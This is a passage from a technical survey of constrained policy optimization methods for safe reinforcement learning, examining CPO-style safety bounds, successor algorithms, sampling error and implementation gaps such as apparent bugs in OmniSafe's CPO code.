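Most of the looseness comes from assuming that changes persist, so the bound can be tightened by accounting for how quickly they fade. Dai and Gluzman replace the factor 1/(1 − γ) in Lemma 3 with an ergodicity coefficient, which measures how long a difference in the robot's current state keeps affecting where it goes. In the two-decision example, this coefficient is 1.99, while the original factor is 100. With the actual average total variation, the permitted excess drops from 0.80 to 0.016, which is about eight times the true error.

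Dai and Gluzman also prove that no smaller coefficient would be valid in general. But their coefficient depends on how the new policy moves between states, which a learning algorithm does not know before running that policy. It also replaces only one of the two factors of 1/(1 − γ) in the slack. The older bound has a single such factor in their paper and in *Embedding Safety into RL*, but only because both papers multiply all returns by 1 − γ, which changes the units.

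Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, drop discounting and bound the change in the long-run average reward per step. They prove that the TRPO and CPO bounds become trivial in this setting. Their replacement uses Kemeny's constant, the average number of steps to reach a state drawn from the policy's long-run distribution. This constant is small when the robot can get anywhere quickly and large when the robot tends to stay in one area. The bound uses the constant's largest value over all policies, and Zhang and Ross acknowledge that computing the coefficient is impractical in high-dimensional problems.

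For tasks with a fixed number of decisions, T, it is possible to avoid discounting in another way. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, study language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They prove that the surrogate's error is at most

2ξT(T − 1)D²,

where ξ is the largest possible absolute return and D is the largest total variation in any state. The argument carries over to a robot because the world's own probabilities are the same under both policies. In an undiscounted version of the two-decision example, the bound is 0.0081, only four times the true error of 0.0020.

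The violation that the CPO bound permits grows quickly with the length of the task, T. For CPO's 15-step task with eight bombs, a KL divergence of 0.01 in every state gives a bound of 16.8, more than twice the largest possible cost. Qi and colleagues also prove a bound that grows more slowly with T and uses the average total variation, but it gives about 34 for this task.

Li and colleagues did a similar calculation for language models, with responses of 4,096 tokens, a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token and a reward between 0 and 1. The classical bound allows an error of 1,677. They consider that bound acceptable for control tasks of around 100 steps, where the same KL divergence allows an error of 0.99, just below the maximum reward. With CPO's δ of 0.01, the bound for 100 steps would be 99.

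Li and colleagues reduce the figure from 1,677 to 4.1 by measuring the change in whole responses directly with total variation. They call the resulting guarantee non-vacuous, but it applies only if the surrogate predicts a gain of more than 4.1. Their calculation assumes a total variation of 0.05 over whole responses, so the true expected reward can change by at most 0.05.

Another approach is to make the surrogate more accurate. In the two-decision example, the surrogate omits only the effect of changing both decisions together, so adding that effect would make it exact. *Reflective Policy Optimization* (2024) studies surrogates that add such higher-order terms. Each additional order multiplies the error bound by γε/(1 − γ), where ε measures the size of the policy change. At γ = 0.995, the extra terms tighten the bound only if ε is below about 0.005, and they loosen it for larger changes.

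## What later trust-region theorems promise at each update

Several later algorithms keep CPO's surrogate and trust region but change how an update recovers from a violation, which quantity they constrain, or how the trust region measures distance. Their theorems still assume exact advantages and averages. Only high-confidence methods account for sampling error, and they need far more data.

### Returning to the limit by projection

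CPO loses its bound relative to d when no policy in the trust region meets the surrogate constraint. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid that case by splitting the update in two. Their algorithm, PCPO, first takes a TRPO step, which maximizes reward within the trust region and ignores cost. It then moves from the resulting policy, π_{k+1/2}, to the closest policy that meets the surrogate constraint:

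minimize D(π, π_{k+1/2}) subject to J_C(π_k) + 1/(1 − γ) × (average of A_C) ≤ d.

D is the average KL divergence. The printed constraint omits the factor 1/(1 − γ), which the theorem requires. The projection has no trust region of its own, so it has a solution as long as some policy meets the constraint.

If π_k is feasible, PCPO's Theorem 3.1 allows the same slack as CPO's Proposition 2. This is because π_k already lies in the set that PCPO projects onto, and projecting a point onto a set does not move it farther from the set's members. The new policy therefore stays about as close to π_k as π_{k+1/2} was. For KL divergence this holds only approximately, for small steps, because KL depends on the order of the two policies.

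Theorem 3.2 covers a current policy that exceeds the limit by b. It replaces δ in the slack with

δ + b² / (2aᵀH⁻¹a),

where a is the gradient of the predicted cost with respect to the network's parameters and H describes how KL divergence grows as they change. The added term is the KL divergence it takes to remove an excess of b. If r is the largest reduction in predicted cost available within one trust region, the slack grows by a factor of √(1 + (b/r)²). An excess of three times r thus makes the slack about 3.2 times larger.

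This improves on CPO's recovery step, whose bound starts from the previous policy's cost rather than from d. The tradeoff is that PCPO's update may leave the trust region, and it goes further outside when the violation is larger. The vector a and the matrix H come from linear and quadratic approximations that are accurate only for small steps, so the theorem is least reliable for the large corrections it was meant to cover. Yang and colleagues also describe a version that projects by ordinary distance between parameters, but their guarantees apply only to the KL version.

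### Other quantities under the limit

A discounted limit gives late harm little weight. Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024), in *ACPO*, therefore limit the long-run average cost per step, which for the workshop robot is the share of its time in the forbidden area. Their update has the same form as CPO's, with advantages measured against this average. Theorem 3.6 states that

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2(δ + V)) σ ε_C,

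where V is the square of the current policy's excess over the limit, or zero if it is feasible. V is unnecessary here: if the update has a solution within the trust region, CPO's argument gives the bound with δ alone.

The constant σ replaces the factors of 1/(1 − γ). It measures how long the robot's current position keeps affecting its later positions, and equals the largest value of (1 − λ)^(−1/2) over the eigenvalues λ of the transition matrix other than 1.

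The constant σ appears to be too small. Suppose the workshop has two zones. In zone A, the robot can choose a slow action, which takes it to zone B with probability 0.01, or a fast action, which always takes it there. From zone B it returns with probability 0.01 whatever it does. The old policy always chooses the slow action and spends half its time in each zone. The new policy chooses the fast action once in every thousand steps in zone A, which raises its share of time in zone B to 52.4%. The largest σ for any policy here is 7.07, so Agnihotri and colleagues' Lemma 3.3 allows a rise of at most 0.35 percentage points. Kemeny's constant, which Zhang and Ross used in their earlier bound for average rewards, allows about 2.5 points, just above the true rise of 2.4. It is therefore safer to replace σ with Kemeny's constant in the theorem, which makes the slack larger.

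ACPO also assumes that under every policy the robot can eventually get from any state to any other. A robot that can fall down a stairwell and stay there violates this assumption, so the theorem does not cover irreversible accidents. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) presents ACPO alongside e-COP, a counterpart for fixed-length episodes, and still calls constraint satisfaction during learning "largely unresolved".

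Averages, discounted or not, also don't show how bad the worst moment was. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) limits the expected value of the largest single-step cost in an episode. Its algorithm, SCPO, adds the largest cost so far, M, to the robot's state. Each step contributes max(cost − M, 0), and these increments add up to the episode's largest cost. CPO-style theory can handle this maximum because it is now written as a sum.

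When the cost of each step is 0 or 1, the expected maximum, J_D, is the probability of entering the forbidden area at least once during an episode. Of the three robots in the introduction, the gambler has J_D = 0.05 and the robot that spends five steps inside every time has J_D = 1. The gambler therefore satisfies a limit of w = 0.05 and the other robot violates it, even though both have the same expected cost.

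SCPO puts the slack inside the constraint:

J_D(π_k) + Σ_s d̄(s) Ā_D(s) + 2(H + 1) ε_D √(δ/2) ≤ w.

Here H + 1 is the number of steps in an episode, d̄(s) is the expected number of visits to state s, and Ā_D and ε_D are the counterparts of Ā and ε_C for the increments. Proposition 1 then guarantees J_D(π_{k+1}) ≤ w, with no extra term added to w. As with CPO's idealized update, a solution always exists if the starting policy is feasible.

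SCPO's built-in margin rules out some useful updates. With δ = 0.01, the margin is about 0.14(H + 1)ε_D. Suppose the current policy is at the limit, and an update lowers the expected maximum by improving the policy's actions in certain states, by the same amount in each. The update passes only if the robot spends at least 14% of its time in those states. SCPO would reject a correction confined to a dangerous corner where the robot spends 1% of its time.

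The trust region is also smaller than it would be if δ were a per-step limit. The visits d̄(s) add up to the number of steps, so δ limits the KL divergence summed over a whole episode. In a 1,000-step episode, δ = 0.01 allows an average KL divergence of at most 0.00001 per step.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their result holds only in expectation, so individual episodes can still violate the constraints. They add that no method can guarantee hard limits at every step of training without prior knowledge of the dynamics.

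Such knowledge might be wrong, for instance if the real floor is slipperier than the simulated one. Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, require the constraint to hold for every transition model in a given set. Like PCPO, their algorithm takes a reward step and then projects, but it evaluates each policy under the worst model for that policy. They prove bounds on worst-case reward improvement and constraint violation at each iteration.

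The central lemma follows from the ordinary bound. Sun and colleagues require a utility to stay above a threshold, so a policy's worst model is the one that gives it the lowest value. The old policy does at least as well in the new policy's worst model as in its own, so a bound on the difference between the two policies' values in that model also bounds the difference between their worst-case values. But this bound depends on the states the old policy would visit in the new policy's worst model, which is unknown until the algorithm chooses the update. Sun and colleagues use the old policy's worst model instead, on the grounds that a small policy change has a small effect on worst-case values.

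The guarantee holds only if the set contains the real world. It also assumes that the model can vary independently for every combination of state and action. This assumption makes the worst case easier to calculate but more pessimistic. For example, a floor could be slippery exactly where the policy is most vulnerable, even if real floors are uniformly slippery or uniformly dry.

### A trust region that contains only safe policies

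*Embedding Safety into RL*, which appeared at ICML 2025, builds the cost limit into the measure of distance between policies. Its algorithm, C-TRPO, adds to the average KL divergence a penalty that grows as the new policy approaches the limit. The penalty depends on each policy's remaining margin,

m = (1 − γ)(d − J_C).

With m_k for the old policy and m for the new one, the divergence is

D_C = average KL + β [φ(m_k) − φ(m) − φ′(m)(m_k − m)],

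where β sets the strength of the penalty and φ is a convex function whose slope becomes infinite at zero. The experiments use φ(x) = x log x, for which the bracket equals

m_k log(m_k/m) − m_k + m.

As m approaches zero, this grows without bound. A trust region of any finite size δ therefore contains only policies below the cost limit, so exact updates from a safe initial policy never violate that limit.

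This guarantee relies on knowing the new policy's true cost. An algorithm with that knowledge could also stay safe by rejecting every policy whose cost exceeds d, without changing the divergence. The new divergence mainly affects how training approaches the limit, because each further increase in cost uses up more of the trust region.

Since the true cost of the new policy is unavailable, C-TRPO uses a surrogate divergence. It replaces m with a predicted margin, m̂, calculated from the surrogate cost. It also swaps the roles of the old and new policies, so the penalty becomes

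m̂ log(m̂/m_k) − m̂ + m_k.

This version does not become infinite at the limit. As m̂ approaches zero, it approaches m_k. Suppose γ = 0.99, the cost limit is 5 and the current policy has a cost of 4, so m_k = 0.01. If the predictions are exact, the penalties are:

| Cost of the new policy | Ideal penalty | Surrogate penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.0019 | 0.0015 |
| 4.9 | 0.014 | 0.0067 |
| 4.99 | 0.036 | 0.0094 |
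| approaching 5 | grows without limit | approaches 0.01 |

With β = 1 and δ = 0.01, the ideal trust region excludes a policy with a cost of 4.9, while the surrogate allows predicted costs up to the limit. Moving from a cost of 4.5 to the limit uses only half of the trust region.

C-TRPO defines the surrogate divergence as infinite beyond the limit, which rules out the same policies as CPO's constraint, those with a predicted cost above d. Using φ(x) = −log x would make the surrogate infinite at the limit as well, but *Embedding Safety into RL* uses x log x because it performed better.

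The surrogate still makes a difference to the worst case. In the units used here, Proposition 4.3 states that

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ L(π_{k+1}) + √(2δ(β)) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²,

where L is the predicted cost and δ(β) is δ minus β times the surrogate penalty. The proof only has to subtract: if the KL divergence and the penalty together are at most δ, the KL divergence alone is at most δ(β).

This bound permits a lower cost than CPO's, and so gives a tighter guarantee, because δ(β) is at most δ. *Embedding Safety into RL* incorrectly describes the bound as "higher" than CPO's.

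The gain is small when the current cost is near the limit, which is where it would matter most. For an update that raises the predicted cost, the penalty cannot exceed m_k. If the current cost is 4.5 and the update uses the whole margin, the slack falls by 29%. If the current cost is 4.9, the slack falls by at most 5%. CPO's slack is usually so large that a reduction of this size rarely makes an uninformative bound useful.

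The paper also claims that as β grows without limit, the bound guarantees that cost never rises. This would require the penalty to use up the entire trust region, but a very large β steers the update towards changes with no predicted effect on cost, which incur no penalty. The whole of δ then remains available for KL divergence, and the slack returns to CPO's value.

A stronger result, Theorem 4.4, guarantees that training never leaves the safe set, but only for a continuous-time version of the algorithm. In that version, the parameters smoothly follow the exact reward gradient as reshaped by the new divergence. With φ(x) = x log x, the speed towards the cost limit falls roughly in proportion to the remaining margin, so the path never reaches the limit. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions and a parametrization that can represent every policy.

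Real updates take finite steps, whose size depends on δ. C-TRPO approximates the penalty by a quadratic, which permits predicted cost to rise by up to √(2δm_k/β) in the scaled units. When the remaining margin m_k is 0.005, this limit is 0.01, twice the margin, so the algorithm relies on a further check to shorten the step. *Embedding Safety into RL* infers from the theorem that a small enough δ and accurate enough advantages would keep every policy safe, but gives no threshold for either. If a policy leaves the safe set, C-TRPO switches to cost-only recovery steps, as CPO does.

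### Limiting the chance of a high cost

A limit on expected cost accepts the gambler because rare disasters average out. Tangri and Calliess instead limit the probability that the cost return exceeds d to at most p. Their algorithm, Canary, uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds this probability using only the mean and variance of the cost return. If the mean μ is below d and the variance is v, the probability of reaching d is at most

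v / (v + (d − μ)²).

Requiring this to be at most p gives the condition

B(π) = (1/p − 1)v − (d − μ)² ≤ 0.

For p = 0.02, the limit must be at least seven standard deviations above the mean. No bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter, but this one is very conservative for many distributions. The gambler's cost return has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 21.8, so the limit must be at least 158, even though the cost return never exceeds 100.

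Variance is not a sum of costs over time, so CPO's theory does not apply to it directly. Canary includes a running total of discounted cost in the robot's state. The square of the cost return can then be written as a sum over steps, where each term is the square of that step's discounted cost plus twice the product of that cost and the previous running total. The update maximizes predicted reward within the trust region, subject to surrogate versions of B ≤ 0 and μ ≤ d.

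Theorem 4.1 bounds how far an exact update can miss these two conditions. Write K for √(2δ)γ/(1 − γ)², and ε₂ for the counterpart of ε_C for the squared cost return. Then

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + Kε_C

B(π_{k+1}) ≤ K [(1/p − 1)ε₂ + 2|d|ε_C + (2ε_C/p)(|J_C(π_k)| + ε_C/(1 − γ))].

The first line is CPO's Proposition 2. The second limits B, and Cantelli's inequality can convert that limit into a limit on probability. With p = 0.02, d = 25, ε_C = 0.01, CPO's values of δ and γ, and a mean cost of 5 before and after the update, the theorem allows B to reach about 42,000, even without the ε₂ term. Cantelli's inequality then guarantees only that the chance of the cost exceeding 25 is at most about 68%. For non-negative costs, Markov's inequality limits that chance to 20% using the mean alone.

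The theorem therefore gives little information about the probability that Canary was designed to control. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that no type of update is guaranteed to satisfy the probability limit. Their bounds, like CPO's, leave out estimation error.

If no policy in the trust region meets both conditions, Canary first tries to lower the mean below d, then to lower B. Theorem 4.1 does not cover these recovery updates, but a corollary still bounds the mean. The bound is relative to d when the update is trying to lower B, but only relative to the previous policy's mean when it is trying to lower the mean itself.

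### When the limit is zero

For some hazards, such as a collision with a person, any positive cost limit seems wrong. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) sets the limit to zero, so a feasible policy has no chance of incurring a cost.

With this limit, CPO spends most of its time on recovery steps, which can teach the robot to avoid a place where it could have learned to act safely. Suppose the reward lies in an aisle where one action is safe and another is dangerous. A recovery step lowers cost partly by making the robot less likely to enter the aisle. Wagner and colleagues construct a small example in which CPO never makes entry more likely than it was at the start, so it never earns the full reward.

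SB-TRPO asks for only part of the possible improvement. Let c* be the lowest cost of any policy in the trust region and q a fixed fraction between 0 and 1. The ideal update maximizes reward subject to

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ J_C(π_k) − q (J_C(π_k) − c*).

If the current cost is 10 and the trust region contains a policy with a cost of 8, then q = 0.7 requires a cost of at most 8.6. The update can optimize reward within that limit. It always has a solution, and the cost never rises.

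Theorem 1 shows that with a finite number of states and actions, the cost converges to the lowest possible value. For q below 1, the reward also converges to the best value achievable at that cost. The theorem gives no rate of convergence. Like the ideal version of C-TRPO, the update requires the true cost of policies that have not been run.

Training may approach zero cost without ever reaching it. The trust region bounds the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, which is infinite if the new policy rules out an action that the old one sometimes takes. So if the initial policy gives every action some probability, every later policy does too. If some sequence of actions leads to a cost, every policy during training then exceeds the zero-cost limit, although by less and less.

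For the computable, gradient-based update, Theorem 2 proves only that some step in the chosen direction lowers the cost if the cost gradient is nonzero. It does not give the length of that step, and a longer one could raise the cost. Wagner and colleagues explicitly leave safety during training out of scope and assume that training happens in simulation or another controlled setting.

### Promises that include sampling error

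High-confidence policy improvement gives a statistical guarantee that can hold for real data. It splits the episodes into two groups, chooses a candidate policy using one, and tests it on the other. It adopts the candidate only if an upper confidence bound on its expected cost is at most d, and otherwise keeps the old policy. The split is necessary because a policy chosen for its low cost on one group of episodes tends to look better on that group than it really is.

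The simplest test uses Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent episodes have costs between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − α the true mean is at most

sample mean + R √(ln(1/α) / (2n)).

At γ = 0.995, a cost of 0 or 1 per step gives R = 200. CPO's smallest batch of 50,000 steps contains 50 episodes of 1,000 steps. The added margin for 95% confidence is about 35, so even a policy with no observed cost would fail the test with a limit of 10. Reducing the margin to 1 takes about 60,000 episodes, or 60 million steps.

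Inequalities that use the measured variance can need far fewer episodes. If the standard deviation is 5, the empirical Bernstein bound needs about 2,400 episodes for the same margin. That is still almost 50 times CPO's batch for a single update.

These figures require running the candidate policy, which is the risk the test was supposed to avoid. Testing it on the old policy's episodes instead requires importance weighting, which multiplies each episode's cost by the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. These weights vary enormously over long episodes. Suppose the old policy turns left or right with probability 0.5 each, and the new one with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. After 100 such decisions, the average squared weight is about 50, so by the usual rule of thumb, 50 weighted episodes are roughly as informative as one episode run with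 the new policy. After 1,000 decisions, the factor is about 10¹⁷.

CPO's surrogate reweights only one action at a time, which avoids this large sampling error but introduces a systematic error that the slack has to cover.

Repeated tests require even more episodes. If each of 1,000 updates has a 5% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe policy, dozens of unsafe policies could get through. Keeping the chance of even one such mistake across all updates to 5% requires α = 0.00005 per update, which by Hoeffding's inequality takes about 3.3 times as many episodes per update as α = 0.05.

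Limits on rare events are even harder to test by counting, because a batch can easily miss those events. Tangri and Calliess show, under several assumptions about the cost distribution, that the relative variance of an estimate based on counting violations grows in proportion to 1/p as p shrinks. For their Cantelli condition, the relative variance depends instead on the share of episodes with any cost at all. Canary's conservative constraint is therefore easier to estimate when costs are common, but the algorithm does not use this to compute a confidence bound.

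Safe policy gradient methods account for sampling error by choosing the batch size and step length together. They collect enough data to be confident that the estimated gradient points in a useful direction, then take a step short enough for the predicted improvement to outweigh the possible error. The error in the estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so each time the true gradient halves, the batch must be four times as large. Each guaranteed improvement therefore needs more data as training converges and the gradients become small.

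## Where the running algorithm departs from the theorem

In practice, CPO solves a simplified version of the theorem's optimization problem using a batch of sampled trajectories, then checks the solution against the same batch. This check detects most errors caused by the simplification, but not errors in the batch itself.

### Computing a step

A policy network has too many parameters for an exact solution. For small steps, Achiam and colleagues therefore approximate the predicted reward and cost by straight lines and the KL divergence by a quadratic. If x is the change in the parameters, the simplified problem is

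maximize gᵀx subject to c + aᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

Here g and a are the gradients of predicted reward and predicted cost, and H describes how the KL divergence grows as the parameters change. The number c = J_C(π_k) − d is the current policy's excess over the limit, which is negative when the policy is feasible. The solution has the form

x = (1/λ) H⁻¹(g − νa),

where λ scales the step to fit the trust region and ν is the weight on cost. With a single cost limit, both numbers have explicit formulas.

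The size of the matrix H is a practical obstacle. CPO's network for the simulated humanoid has about 9,000 parameters, so H has about 81 million entries. CPO uses the conjugate gradient method to approximate H⁻¹g and H⁻¹a by repeatedly multiplying vectors by H, without ever inverting it. To keep this calculation stable, implementations often add a small multiple of the identity matrix to H, which is called damping. FSRL, an open-source library, uses a damping coefficient of 0.1 by default. Damping shortens the steps, but it also makes the cost look harder to reduce than it is.

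The type of step depends on how c compares with r = √(2δ aᵀH⁻¹a), the largest reduction in predicted cost available within the trust region.

- If c is below −r, no step in the trust region can reach the limit, so CPO ignores cost and takes a TRPO step.
- If c is between −r and r, the limit cuts through the trust region and CPO uses the full formula.
- If c is above r, no step can bring the predicted cost down to the limit. CPO then takes a recovery step, which moves as far as the trust region allows in the direction that lowers predicted cost fastest.

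With a limit of 25 and r = 3, a policy gets a TRPO step if its measured cost is 20, a constrained step if it is 24, and a recovery step if it is 30.

### What the line search repairs

The approximations can produce a step that violates the original constraints. Suppose a policy takes a risky action with probability 0.10, controlled by a single parameter through a logistic function. With a KL limit of δ = 0.01, the linear approximation predicts that the longest step allowed by the quadratic approximation to the KL divergence will raise this probability to 0.142. The step actually raises it to 0.151. The true KL divergence is about 0.013, which is 28% over the limit.

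CPO therefore ends each update with a backtracking line search, which shortens the step until the proposed policy satisfies both the surrogate cost constraint and the KL limit. In the example, multiplying the step by 0.8 reduces the KL divergence to 0.008.

The line search makes the numerical approximations fairly harmless to safety. Proposition 2 requires only that the new policy meet the two constraints, so a poor solution mainly lowers reward. OmniSafe's documentation page on a competing algorithm, *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, lists three sources of error in CPO: sampling, the linear and quadratic approximations, and conjugate gradient. The line search largely corrects for the last two, but it relies on the same samples as the rest of the update.

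| Part of the update | Premise it breaks | Can the line search repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and quadratic approximations | The new policy meets both constraints | Yes, as measured on the batch |
| Conjugate gradient | The new policy meets both constraints | Yes, as measured on the batch |
| Measuring the current cost from a batch | Exact averages | No |
| Estimating cost advantages with a critic | Exact cost advantages | No |
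| Giving all sampled states equal weight | Averages over the discounted state distribution | No |
| Recovery step | The update has a solution | No, Proposition 2 does not apply |

The theorem averages over the discounted state distribution, in which early steps count for more. *Embedding Safety into RL*, as is common, estimates the KL divergence with a plain average that weights all sampled states equally. In a 1,000-step episode with γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps have 63% of the weight in the theorem but are only 10% of the samples. If a new policy has a KL divergence of 0.05 during those steps and zero afterwards, the plain average is 0.005, which is within a limit of 0.01, but the discounted average is about 0.032, which exceeds it.

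In Achiam and colleagues' pseudocode, recovery steps go through the same line search, which enforces the sampled versions of both constraints. Implemented as written, this test would reject most recovery steps, because CPO takes one only when, by its estimate, no policy in the trust region meets the cost constraint.

### A widely available implementation

The CPO implementation in OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, uses a more lenient test. Its line search tries up to 20 step lengths, each 0.8 times the previous one. When the measured cost is above the limit, a step passes the cost test if it does not raise the predicted cost, even if some policy in the trust region could have met the limit. An update accepted after a measured violation may therefore fail the premise of Proposition 2, in which case only the weaker bound, which starts from the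 previous policy's cost, applies.

If no step length passes, OmniSafe keeps the old policy. This is harmless when the old policy is feasible, but otherwise the robot runs the same unsafe policy for another batch.

Two further details of this code weaken the constraint more seriously, the first being a mismatch of units. CPO's constraint multiplies the average cost advantage by 1/(1 − γ) to convert it into a change in total discounted cost, but OmniSafe's CPO file compares the average advantage per step directly with the room left under the limit per episode. For a policy with a cost of 20 and a limit of 25, the line search accepts any rise of up to 5 in the average advantage. With γ = 0.99, that corresponds to a predicted rise of 500 in discounted cost, although the discounted total cannot exceed 100 when each step has a cost of 0 or 1. The comparison would be correct only if another part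 of the library rescaled the advantages.

The same mismatch makes the code's value of r 100 times too small. If the true r is 3, the code treats the limit as out of reach unless the measured cost is within 0.03 of it. The code then takes TRPO steps almost everywhere below the limit and recovery steps almost everywhere above it.

The formula for ν also appears to have a sign error. For the maximization problem above, the correct weight is

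ν = max(0, λc + gᵀH⁻¹a) / (aᵀH⁻¹a).

Achiam and colleagues derive the formula for ν from a minimization problem, where the second term has a minus sign. OmniSafe keeps the minus sign but uses the gradient for maximization. As a result, ν is zero when the policy is below the cost limit and higher reward comes with higher cost, which is when the constraint matters most.

Suppose there are two parameters, with H the identity matrix, g = (1, 1), a = (1, 0), c = −0.05 and δ = 0.01. The correct step is about (0.05, 0.13), which raises predicted cost by 0.05, the most the constraint allows. OmniSafe's formulas give (0.1, 0.1), which raises predicted cost by 0.1. A correct line search would shorten that step, but OmniSafe's does not, because the mismatch of units makes its test too lenient.

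Together, these details make CPO nearly alternate between two objectives. It updates the policy to increase reward until a batch shows too much cost, then to reduce cost until a batch looks safe again. Results from this code therefore provide little evidence of how well the update in Proposition 2 would work.

### Noise in the measured cost

Even a faithful implementation has to estimate the current policy's cost from a limited number of episodes. Suppose the limit is 25, each batch contains 30 episodes, and the cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 30. The standard error of the batch average is then

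30 / √30 ≈ 5.5.

A policy with a true cost of 30 has about an 18% chance of appearing feasible.

The error carries over to the next policy. Suppose the current policy's true cost is 24 and the batch average comes out one standard error too low, at 18.5. The constraint then allows predicted cost to rise by 6.5, although true cost can rise by only 1 before it reaches the limit. If the trust region is large enough for CPO to use the full 6.5, and the predicted change is exact, the next policy's true cost will be 30.5. The line search does not prevent this because it uses the same batch average.

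If errors in both directions are equally likely, an update that aims exactly at the limit will exceed it about half the time. To keep the chance of a violation at 5% per update, CPO would have to aim for a cost of about 16 instead of 25. Collecting more data would also help, but reducing the standard error to 1 takes 900 episodes per batch. With 1,000 steps per episode, a training run of ten million steps would then allow only 11 updates, compared with 333 for batches of 30 episodes.

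Noise also affects which kind of step CPO takes. If r = 3 and the true cost is exactly at the limit, 29% of batches trigger a recovery step and another 29% trigger a TRPO step that ignores cost. Only the remaining 42% lead to the constrained update that the theory covers.

Even with infinite data, CPO can violate its constraint, because the surrogate can still be wrong without sampling error, as in the earlier two-decision example. *Embedding Safety into RL* therefore slightly overstates the guarantee when it says CPO ensures constraint satisfaction "in the infinite sample limit". The paper is right that noisy estimates add to the problem. It also points out that CPO's constraint has no effect until the policy is close to violating it, which leaves little time to react.

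C-TRPO makes some allowance for noise after a violation by continuing its recovery steps until the measured cost falls to 80% of the limit, a rule called hysteresis. In the example above, recovery would end at 20 instead of 25, so a policy with a true cost of 25 would have an 18% chance of ending recovery by luck, compared with 50% under CPO's rule. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, who developed C-TRPO, found that adding hysteresis to CPO made it safer too.

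### Cost shaping as a safety margin

Achiam and colleagues anticipated these problems and, in most of their experiments, added a safety margin to each step's cost. The margin is the probability of soon entering an unsafe state, as predicted by a small neural network. CPO applies the limit to this larger total.

For the four-legged robot and the humanoid, the network predicts 20 steps ahead. Suppose the humanoid always enters the unsafe zone once and stays for 10 steps, and the network predicts this perfectly. The humanoid then incurs an extra cost of 1 on each of the 20 steps before it enters. Its true cost is 10, but the cost that CPO constrains is at least 30.

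Because the added cost is never negative, Proposition 2 still bounds the true cost if its other premises hold. But the size of the margin depends on the policy. The margin is almost zero when a robot stays far from danger, which is sensible, but also when it approaches a danger that the network fails to recognize. An unfamiliar route could therefore mislead the cost critic and remove the safety margin at the same time.

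Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with and without this addition and measured the true cost. They report that the addition almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, and that CPO nearly met the limit even without it. These results are good evidence that a margin can work in simulated tasks with a clear boundary. They do not show that the theorem's premises held, since a large enough margin can hide substantial errors in the estimates.

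### How accurate the gradients are

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues measured such estimates directly as early as 2018, in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, although for reward instead of cost. They trained simulated robots to walk or hop with TRPO and with PPO, a related algorithm that limits policy changes by clipping, and stopped at several points to test the quantities that the algorithms use.

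Repeated gradient estimates for the same policy, each made from fresh data, were compared with a reference gradient calculated from ten million state-action pairs. At about 2,000 pairs per update, which was standard at the time, the estimates often differed widely in direction from the reference. Some were uncorrelated or even negatively correlated with it. The estimates became worse as training progressed and were worst for the humanoid, the hardest task. The policies still kept improving, so poor gradient estimates can be useful on average.

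Working well on average is less reassuring for a cost limit than for reward. Reward can recover from a few bad updates, but a claim about every update fails if even one exceeds the permitted cost.

Ilyas and colleagues also found that the surrogate predicted the true reward fairly well early in training. Later, at the usual sample size, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. With several orders of magnitude more data, TRPO's surrogate matched the true reward much better, whereas PPO's often still did not. For TRPO, whose update CPO extends, the main problem therefore seems to have been too little data.

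These findings do not carry over directly to CPO, because Achiam and colleagues used batches of 50,000 or 100,000 steps, 25 to 50 times larger than the usual batches in the 2018 tests. CPO's gradient estimates were therefore probably more accurate. But the number of complete episodes can matter more than the number of steps, because steps from the same episode are closely correlated. Each humanoid batch contained only about 50 full-length episodes, and if costs are rare, most of them may contain no information about danger.

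### Trust regions and value estimates

Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, question whether trust regions are why these algorithms work. They point out that the solution to TRPO's simplified problem always lies on the edge of the trust region, because the predicted reward is linear. TRPO therefore attempts the largest permitted step, while the theory favours the smallest. CPO's objective has the same form, so its updates will usually reach the KL limit too. The slack in Proposition 2 is then close to its maximum for the chosen δ, apart from changes in ε_C.

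Wang and colleagues also tested PPO on a one-legged hopping robot. The standard version repeatedly exceeded the limit that its clipping is meant to enforce, but it earned more reward than two alternatives that stayed within the limit. They propose that it did better because it trains its value network, the reward equivalent of the cost critic, for more steps between updates. When they gave the basic policy gradient algorithm more such steps and changed nothing else, it matched or beat PPO on standard control tasks.

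Wang and colleagues list defaults for TRPO-style training that range from 5 value-network training steps per update in OpenAI Baselines to 80 in Spinning Up. If accurate value estimates matter this much for reward, accurate cost estimates probably matter at least as much for safety. Two programs with the same algorithm name and trust region could then behave very differently.

Wang and colleagues also challenge the straight-line approximation. In chaotic tasks, tiny differences in a robot's position grow quickly, so a small change in the policy can have large effects. They estimate that the change in return scales with the size of the parameter change raised to the power

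α = −log γ / Λ,

where Λ measures how fast the differences grow. With γ = 0.99 and Λ = 0.1, α is about 0.1. Halving the parameter change would then reduce the change in return by only 7%, and a straight line would be a poor guide even to small steps.

This concern is weaker for policies that choose actions with substantial randomness. The bounds behind Proposition 2 imply that expected cost changes by at most a constant times the average total variation between the old and new policies. For a typical randomized policy, this variation shrinks in proportion to the parameter change when that change is small. A given parameter change produces a larger total variation as the policy becomes more deterministic, so the linear approximation may become less reliable late in training, when policies are usually less random.

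### How far off the critics are

The value networks that these algorithms rely on can be very inaccurate. Ilyas and colleagues found that a value network for a walking robot predicted its training targets with small error, even on new data, but its error relative to the true expected returns was about 50%. The two errors differed because the targets were partly based on the network's own earlier predictions.

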